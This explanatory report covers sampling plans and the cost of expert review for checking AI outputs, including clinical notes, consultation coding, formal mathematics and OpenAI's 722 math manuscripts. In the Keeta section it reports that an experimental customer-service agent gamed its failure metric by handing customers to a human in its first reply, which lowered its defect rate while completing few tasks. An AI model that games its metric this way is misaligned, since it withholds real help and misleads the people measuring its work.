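Neither study gives the error rate of a lot in routine use. Asgari and colleagues, who worked with a company that makes an AI scribe, compared 18 experimental set-ups to find better ones, so their averages include results from both good and bad prompts. A hospital would need a new random sample from the version it uses.

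### A public consultation

Governments receive thousands of free-text replies when they consult the public about a proposed law, and officials have to sort them by theme. In May 2025, the UK government published results from Consult, an AI tool that Scottish officials had used on a consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The lot contained more than 2,000 responses to six open questions. The tool proposed themes, officials refined them, and the tool then assigned each response to the refined themes. Because this was the tool's first live use, officials reviewed every response instead of a sample.

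The government reported that the differences between the AI's assignments and the reviewed ones had a negligible effect on the ranking of the themes. This supports using the tool to identify the most common concerns. It is weaker evidence that the AI classified individual responses correctly, because errors can cancel out. If 800 people raise safety and 500 raise cost, the AI could label 100 safety responses as cost and 100 cost responses as safety without changing either total.

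Anchoring may also have led the officials to accept some of the AI's codes. A stricter test would have two officials code a random sample without seeing the AI's answers, then compare how often the AI disagrees with each official to how often the officials disagree with each other.

### A customer-service system that counts only confirmed failures

The food-delivery company Keeta, part of Meituan, uses an AI agent to handle complaints in seven regions, including Brazil and Hong Kong. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe how the company trained its own model to replace GPT-5.4. They had no program that could certify a whole conversation as correct, so they used an outside AI model to look for failures.

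A screening model gives each conversation a suspicion score. Selected conversations then go through a detailed analysis and a separate AI review. A conversation counts as bad only if the reviewer confirms the failure and a final check finds the evidence complete:

confirmed-bad rate = confirmed failures / all conversations in the test

In the final test, the inspection confirmed 11 failures in 559 simulated conversations, or 1.97%. The denominator includes inconclusive conversations and those that never reached the detailed analysis. Jiang and colleagues describe this rate as a conservative lower bound on the true defect rate, provided the confirmed failures are real. They haven't yet calibrated it against human reviewers. If the inspection catches half of the failures, the true rate would be about 3.9%.

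The confirmed-bad rate for GPT-5.4 was 4.60%. The new model would still rank better unless the inspection were less than 43% as good at catching its failures as at catching those of GPT-5.4. (The 4.60% doesn't correspond to a whole number of conversations out of 559, so the two rates may have different denominators.)

A low confirmed-bad rate can also mean that the agent is doing very little. One experimental version learned to hand customers to a human in its first reply. Its rate was 1.88%, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Jiang and colleagues therefore combine the rate with a score for completing the task.

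The company could turn its lower bound into an estimate with little change to its process. It already inspects some live conversations with low suspicion scores to look for new kinds of failure. If it chose these at random with known probabilities and had people judge them, it could use the two-stage correction to estimate how many failures the screening misses.

### An audit of formal mathematics

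Lean can confirm that a theorem translated into its formal language is well formed, but not that the translation keeps the original meaning. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often the meaning changes. They gave several AI systems 227 statements from university textbooks to translate and had the language models GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro judge the results.

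Lean accepted 198 of the 227 translations by the researchers' own AI agent, or 87.2%. Both judges accepted 131, or 57.7%. Three mathematical reviewers, who did not see the judges' grades, then examined the other 67 translations that Lean had accepted. A majority of the reviewers found 54 to be wrong and 13 to be right.

An expert also reviewed a random sample of accepted translations and confirmed 67 of the 70 that both judges had passed. If the same 4.3% error rate holds for all 131 that both judges passed, about six were wrong. Adding the 54 confirmed errors gives about 60 wrong translations among the 198 that Lean had accepted, or 30%. The researchers could read every rejected translation because there were only 67, and they used the random sample to estimate how many errors the judges had missed.

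In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues drew 60 of the statements at random and had Aristotle, another AI system, translate them. One output was missing. The judges agreed with the majority of the three reviewers on 54 of the other 59 (91.5%, with a 95% interval of 82% to 96%). Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other on only 76% to 91% of cases, so some of the disagreements concern what counts as a faithful translation.

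The judges became less useful when the translations improved, because there were fewer errors to find but the false alarms continued. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements translated by each of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A later review found that only four of the 54 rejections, or 7%, were real translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review, which included its own translations, so the 7% may be too low. Lean provided some independent support by proving that nine pairs of translations with different grades were equivalent.

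### How often people justify their sample sizes

Published samples rarely come with a reason for their size. Klie and colleagues had noticed the same omission in projects that label training data. In an earlier survey, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2024), Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. They rated most good or excellent at managing quality, but 30% subpar.

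Even the Broiler Chicken order gives no derivation for its sample sizes of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents. These sizes work well in Forrest's example, where the best possible division of 3,000 documents would reduce the margin of error on recall only from 2.6 to 2.3 percentage points. They work less well when responsive documents are rare. For the company that found 10,000 responsive emails among its one million, a sample of 2,000 from the null set would contain about 20 responsive emails, so recall could be anywhere from 40% to 62%.

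A large number of ratings can also come from a small sample. The 720 ratings that Megahed and colleagues reported covered only 30 recall notices. Even if every rating had been perfect, a random sample of 30 notices would be compatible with errors in up to 9.5% of all notices. Megahed and colleagues recommend the method mainly where people can check a sample against the source, and advise against it where errors could be serious and nobody plans to review the results.

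Software developers leave similar gaps. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 popular open-source projects that build AI agents. Of the 156 whose agents could affect outside networks or services, 143 had some form of approval or authorization control. Few tests checked for failures at the limits of an agent's authority, under attack or across several steps. This is indirect evidence about sampling, because a public code repository doesn't show how a company audits its agent's outputs after release.

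## What expert review costs and when it pays

Establishing a 1% bound on the error rate takes 299 reviews that find no errors. A physician checking notes at ten minutes each would need about 50 hours, while a mathematician checking proofs at ten hours each would need about 3,000 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

### Time and price per review

Reading screening mammograms is among the quickest kinds of expert review. Lång and colleagues (2023), who ran a Swedish trial of AI-supported screening, assumed that a radiologist reads 50 an hour. Lawyers also review documents quickly, but the number of documents can make the total cost high. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) described a review in which 225 lawyers spent four months on 1.6 million documents. It cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per document.

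Code takes longer. Sadowski and colleagues (2018) found that the median developer at Google spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing about four changes, which suggests roughly 40 minutes per change. Reviewers of research papers took a median of five hours per review, according to a 2018 survey by Publons, a company that kept records of peer reviews.

The closest match to reviewing AI output is GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks such as writing legal briefs and nursing care plans. Experts from each occupation graded the results. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average review at 109 minutes and $86, compared with 404 minutes and $361 for an expert to do the task from scratch.

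| Item | Time or price per review | Cost of 299 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Screening mammogram | 1.2 minutes | 6 hours |
| Legal document | $8.50 | $2,500 |
| Code change | About 40 minutes | About 200 hours |
| Professional work product | 109 minutes, $86 | 540 hours, $26,000 |
| Research paper | 5 hours | 1,500 hours |

These figures measure somewhat different things. The legal price is for a first reading under a deadline, and a senior lawyer checking a validation sample would cost more per document. Peer reviewers judge whether a paper deserves publication, which takes less time than checking every step of a proof.

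The ten-minute review time for a clinical note is an assumption, and it doesn't include checking most of the source material. If the physician also listens to a 15-minute recording, each review takes 25 minutes, and establishing the 1% bound takes 125 hours instead of 50. Without the recording, though, the physician can't tell what the note left out.

Adjudication costs little if a second expert sees only the notes the first expert objected to. If the first expert objects to 6% of notes and each takes 20 minutes to adjudicate, this adds an average of 1.2 minutes per note reviewed. Having two physicians read every note doubles the cost, even before anyone resolves their disagreements.

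The wait for a review can be much longer than the work itself. In the Publons survey, reviewers typically took more than two weeks to return a review that required five hours of work. At Google, the median change cleared review in under four hours. A hospital can shorten the wait by hiring more physicians, but a proof may have only a few qualified readers in the world, all of whom have other work.

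### From minutes to budgets

The table multiplies the number of clean reviews for each bound by three review times.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean reviews | 5 minutes each | 1 hour each | 10 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours | 59 hours | 590 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours | 299 hours | 2,990 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours | 2,995 hours | 29,950 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours | 29,956 hours | 299,560 hours |

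At $100 an hour, a 1% bound costs about $2,500 with five-minute reviews and $299,000 with ten-hour reviews. With ten-hour reviews, a 0.1% bound costs $3 million and would take one expert about 17 years.

These budgets assume that reviewers notice every error. To allow for missed errors, a hospital can have physicians read each note more slowly or review more notes. Suppose physicians catch 50% of errors in a ten-minute review and 90% in a 25-minute review. A 1% bound then takes 598 quick reviews, or 100 hours, compared with 332 slow ones, or 138 hours. Quick reading takes less time here, but only if physicians catch 50% of every kind of error, including omissions.

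### Deming's all-or-none rule

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming asked when inspection is worth its cost, and in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) he gave a simple rule. Let k₁ be the cost of reviewing one output, k₂ the cost of an error that gets through, and p the error rate. If reviewers check n outputs in a lot of N and correct every error they find, then

total cost = n × k₁ + (N − n) × p × k₂

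Each additional review adds k₁ and saves p × k₂ on average. If the saving is larger, it is larger for every output in the lot, so the hospital should review them all. If it is smaller, the hospital should review none. The threshold is

p = k₁ / k₂

If a review costs $50 and a missed error costs $20,000, the threshold is an error rate of 0.25%. In a lot of 100,000 notes, reviewing everything costs $5 million. At an error rate of 1%, reviewing nothing costs $20 million, so full review is cheaper. At 0.1%, reviewing nothing costs $2 million, so full review would waste $3 million. Reviewing half the lot always costs something in between.

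If reviewers notice only a share s of errors, each review prevents less harm and the threshold rises to k₁ / (s × k₂). When s is 70%, the threshold is 0.36%.

The hospital can apply the rule separately to different kinds of notes. Suppose again that 20 severe errors, each costing $1 million, are all in the 2,000 notes that record a medication change. Physicians can read all 2,000 for $100,000 and prevent up to $20 million of harm. Reading the other 98,000 would cost $4.9 million and prevent none of it.

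Deming's rule does not use a sample to decide about a lot. The statistician Alexander Mood proved in 1943 that if the error rate is known and constant, and errors occur independently, the number of errors in a sample gives no information about the number in the rest of the lot.

### When the error rate is unknown or changes

A hospital rarely knows its scribe's error rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, and any update can change that rate. Sampling a lot helps the hospital find out whether the lot's error rate is above or below the threshold.

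Suppose a clinic group produces 10,000 notes a week. The error rate is 0.1% in nine weeks out of ten, but in the tenth something goes wrong and the rate rises to 2%. The average is 0.29%, slightly above the threshold, so under Deming's rule, applied to the average, the group should read every note. Suppose instead that the group reviews 300 notes a week and reads the rest only if it finds at least two errors.

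| Policy | Cost in a good week | Cost in a bad week | Average weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $200,000 | $4,000,000 | $580,000 |
| Review everything | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Review 300, then decide | $220,000 | $556,000 | $253,000 |
| Know the rate in advance | $200,000 | $500,000 | $230,000 |

The sample costs $15,000 a week and reduces the average cost by almost half compared with full review. It works because the rate is much higher in bad weeks than in good ones. If the rate moved only between 0.2% and 0.3%, 300 reviews would be too few to distinguish the two, but a wrong decision would also cost much less.

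Dodge and Romig approached cost differently, by fixing the consumer's risk and then minimising the work. Since inspectors at Bell checked every piece in a rejected lot, the quantity to minimise was

average number inspected = n + (chance of rejection) × (N − n)

In the example of 1,000-piece lots, the process normally produces 0.45% defects, and every plan in the table has a 10% chance of accepting a lot with 3% defects.

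| Defects allowed | Sample | Normal lots rejected | Average number inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 29% | 340 |
| 1 | 124 | 11% | 219 |
| 2 | 170 | 4% | 205 |
| 3 | 209 | 2% | 221 |

The smallest sample leads to the most work because it rejects so many good lots. Allowing two defects leads to the least work. Allowing more than two requires a larger sample, which adds more work than it saves by avoiding rejections.

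A hospital that can't read every note in a rejected lot can still use the method by replacing N − n with the cost of what it does instead. If regenerating and resampling the notes is cheap, the zero-error plan may cost the least after all.

### Pricing a review of 722 manuscripts

The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 are a small lot, but each takes a great deal of expert time to review. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A careful reader could easily need longer than that to check one. Major results usually take months or years to win acceptance, as International Business Times Australia notes, so ten hours per manuscript is an optimistic assumption.

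Mathematicians would need 225 clean reviews, or 31% of the lot, to rule out eight or more faulty manuscripts at 95% confidence. At ten hours each, the reviews would take 2,250 hours, or about 11 weeks for forty mathematicians each working five hours a week. Ruling out an error rate of 10%, a looser claim, would take only 28 clean reviews, or 280 hours.

Reviewers would need less time if they sampled the manuscripts with Lean proofs separately. If 42% of the manuscripts have one, the same share as for the main results, about 303 have a Lean proof and 419 don't. Ruling out eight or more faulty manuscripts among the 419 takes 130 full reviews, or 1,300 hours. Doing the same for the other 303 takes 94 reviews, which can be shorter because the computer has checked the steps. If each of those took one hour, the total would fall from 2,250 hours to about 1,400. But the claim would be weaker, because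 up to seven faulty manuscripts could remain in each group, and the joint confidence could be as low as 90%.

The shorter review still requires an expert. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how researchers translated the main statements of 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them, and the researchers confirmed and corrected these mistakes before publication. In seven other cases, the audits found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

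A Lean proof may also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the manuscript. This seems to have happened with OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes paper, released in September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code describes a solution, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two proofs. The mismatch may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but someone who wants to learn the method from the paper can't rely on the Lean proof to check the written argument.

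Reviewers also need to know what "has a Lean proof" covers. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, records whether a Lean file exists separately from whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, and warns that a listed file may not have passed a compilation test. In one family of nine manuscripts, only four had Lean files. Another family relied on an outside paper from August that no referee had checked. A reader who checks only the new manuscript will miss an error in the paper it depends on.

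Sampling whole families of related manuscripts can save time, because a mathematician who has learned the background for one manuscript can read the next more quickly. Ruling out eight or more faulty families among 372 requires checking 116 families. At an average of nearly two manuscripts per family, that is again about 225 manuscripts, so the saving comes only from the faster reading.

A random sample can also fail because reviewers don't want to read the manuscripts in it. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". If reviewers replace such manuscripts with clearer ones, the sample no longer represents the lot and probably leaves out many of the errors.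 The safest rule is to count a manuscript as a failure if a qualified reader can't follow it.

### What checking has found so far

According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI's own audit led to the three withdrawals and 14 revisions. Three invalid manuscripts alone would probably cause the original release to fail the zero-error plan, because a random sample of 225 has a 67% chance of including at least one of them.

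The largest set of errors reported since comes from OSVerify, an AI checker in which one agent looks for possible errors and another judges whether they are real. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes running it on 11 of OpenAI's preprints, each of which claimed progress on a central problem. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision.

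The 11 manuscripts were not a random sample, and Liu, who also works on OSVerify, has an interest in its success. Still, whether the lot passes depends heavily on what counts as an error. If any nontrivial mistake counts, a random sample of 225 has a 98% chance of including at least one of the 11 and failing the lot. If only a false main conclusion counts, none of the 11 would fail it.

Human experts have mostly looked at manuscripts in their own fields. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 and found only seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut was overwhelmed by even the list of abstracts, which runs to about 40 pages.

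Infobae reported in late November that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. That month, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said he didn't know whether anyone understood OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article. The result had already simplified his research, although nobody had finished checking the proof.

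Spending 600 hours reviewing a random sample of 60 manuscripts would give a rough error rate for the release. If six were faulty, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 4% to 20%. The reviewers would first have to save a copy of the repository, because OpenAI continues to correct it.

Whether to review all 722 depends on what a wrong result costs. If a review costs $1,000 and each undetected error wastes $20,000 of other people's work, Deming's threshold is 5%, near the bottom of that interval. But the cost of an error varies enormously, because a false lemma that nobody uses wastes almost nothing, while one that twenty later papers rely on can invalidate all of them.

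### When review uses up the saving

AI drafts save less than they seem to if an expert has to check each one. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the effect for GDPval. An AI model drafts the work, an expert reviews it, and if the draft isn't good enough the expert does the task from scratch. If w is the share of drafts that are good enough, then

average time = drafting + review + (1 − w) × time to do the task

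GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 4.5 minutes per task, roughly 90 times faster than an expert, who took 404 minutes. Graders rated its work at least as good as an expert's about 39% of the time. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each output and redoes the other 61% of tasks, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than an expert working alone.

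Newer models do better, but review time limits the speedup. If every draft were good enough, the process would still take 113.5 minutes and be only 3.6 times faster. A model that drafted instantly would hardly improve on that. To save more time, a firm has to shorten reviews or stop reviewing every draft. If it stops reviewing every draft, it can review a random sample to estimate how many bad drafts it is accepting.

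Reviewing AI output also takes up experts' time in software development. In a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). They accepted fewer than 44% of the tools' suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the output. The tools dated from early 2025, and METR's later data pointed towards a speed-up, so the trial is better evidence about how long checking takes than about what current tools can do.

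Faros AI (2025), which sells software for tracking engineering work, found that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more code changes, while review times rose by 91%. This wasn't an experiment, and those teams may differ from others in many ways. Still, if the number of changes doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't, either changes wait longer or reviewers spend less time on each.

The hospital network would reach this limit if it tried to review every note. Reviewing its 4,800 daily notes at ten minutes each would take 800 hours, the full working day of 100 physicians. If the scribe saves five minutes of writing per note, or 2,800 hours a week, full review would take twice as much time as the scribe saves. The table shows what reviewing a sample from the weekly lot of 33,600 notes would require instead.

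| Claim about the weekly lot | Clean reviews needed | Hours | Share of the time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% wrong | 297 | 50 | 2% |
| Under 0.1% wrong | About 2,830 | 470 | 17% |
| At most three wrong notes | About 17,700 | 2,950 | 105% |

The network can easily afford to test the 1% bound every week. It could also afford to test the 0.1% bound weekly, though it might prefer to do so only after an update. Testing the bound of about 0.01% costs more than the scribe saves. For errors that rare, the network would do better to spend the time reviewing the riskiest notes or on a pharmacist's check.

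In mathematics, Liu writes that "verification has become the expensive step". Experts can save time by checking a result only when someone wants to use it. When an AI system called Pharos produced a new proof of a known geometry theorem related to the Hartshorne conjecture, its AI verifier accepted 273 intermediate facts, and the final proof used four of them. An expert who checked each fact as it appeared would have spent almost all of that time on facts the proof didn't use. The AI verifier did have to check them, because false lemmas otherwise accumulate and ruin the run, as Liu found.

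Waiting works less well for clinical notes. The next doctor may rely on a note within hours, without knowing whether anyone has reviewed it.
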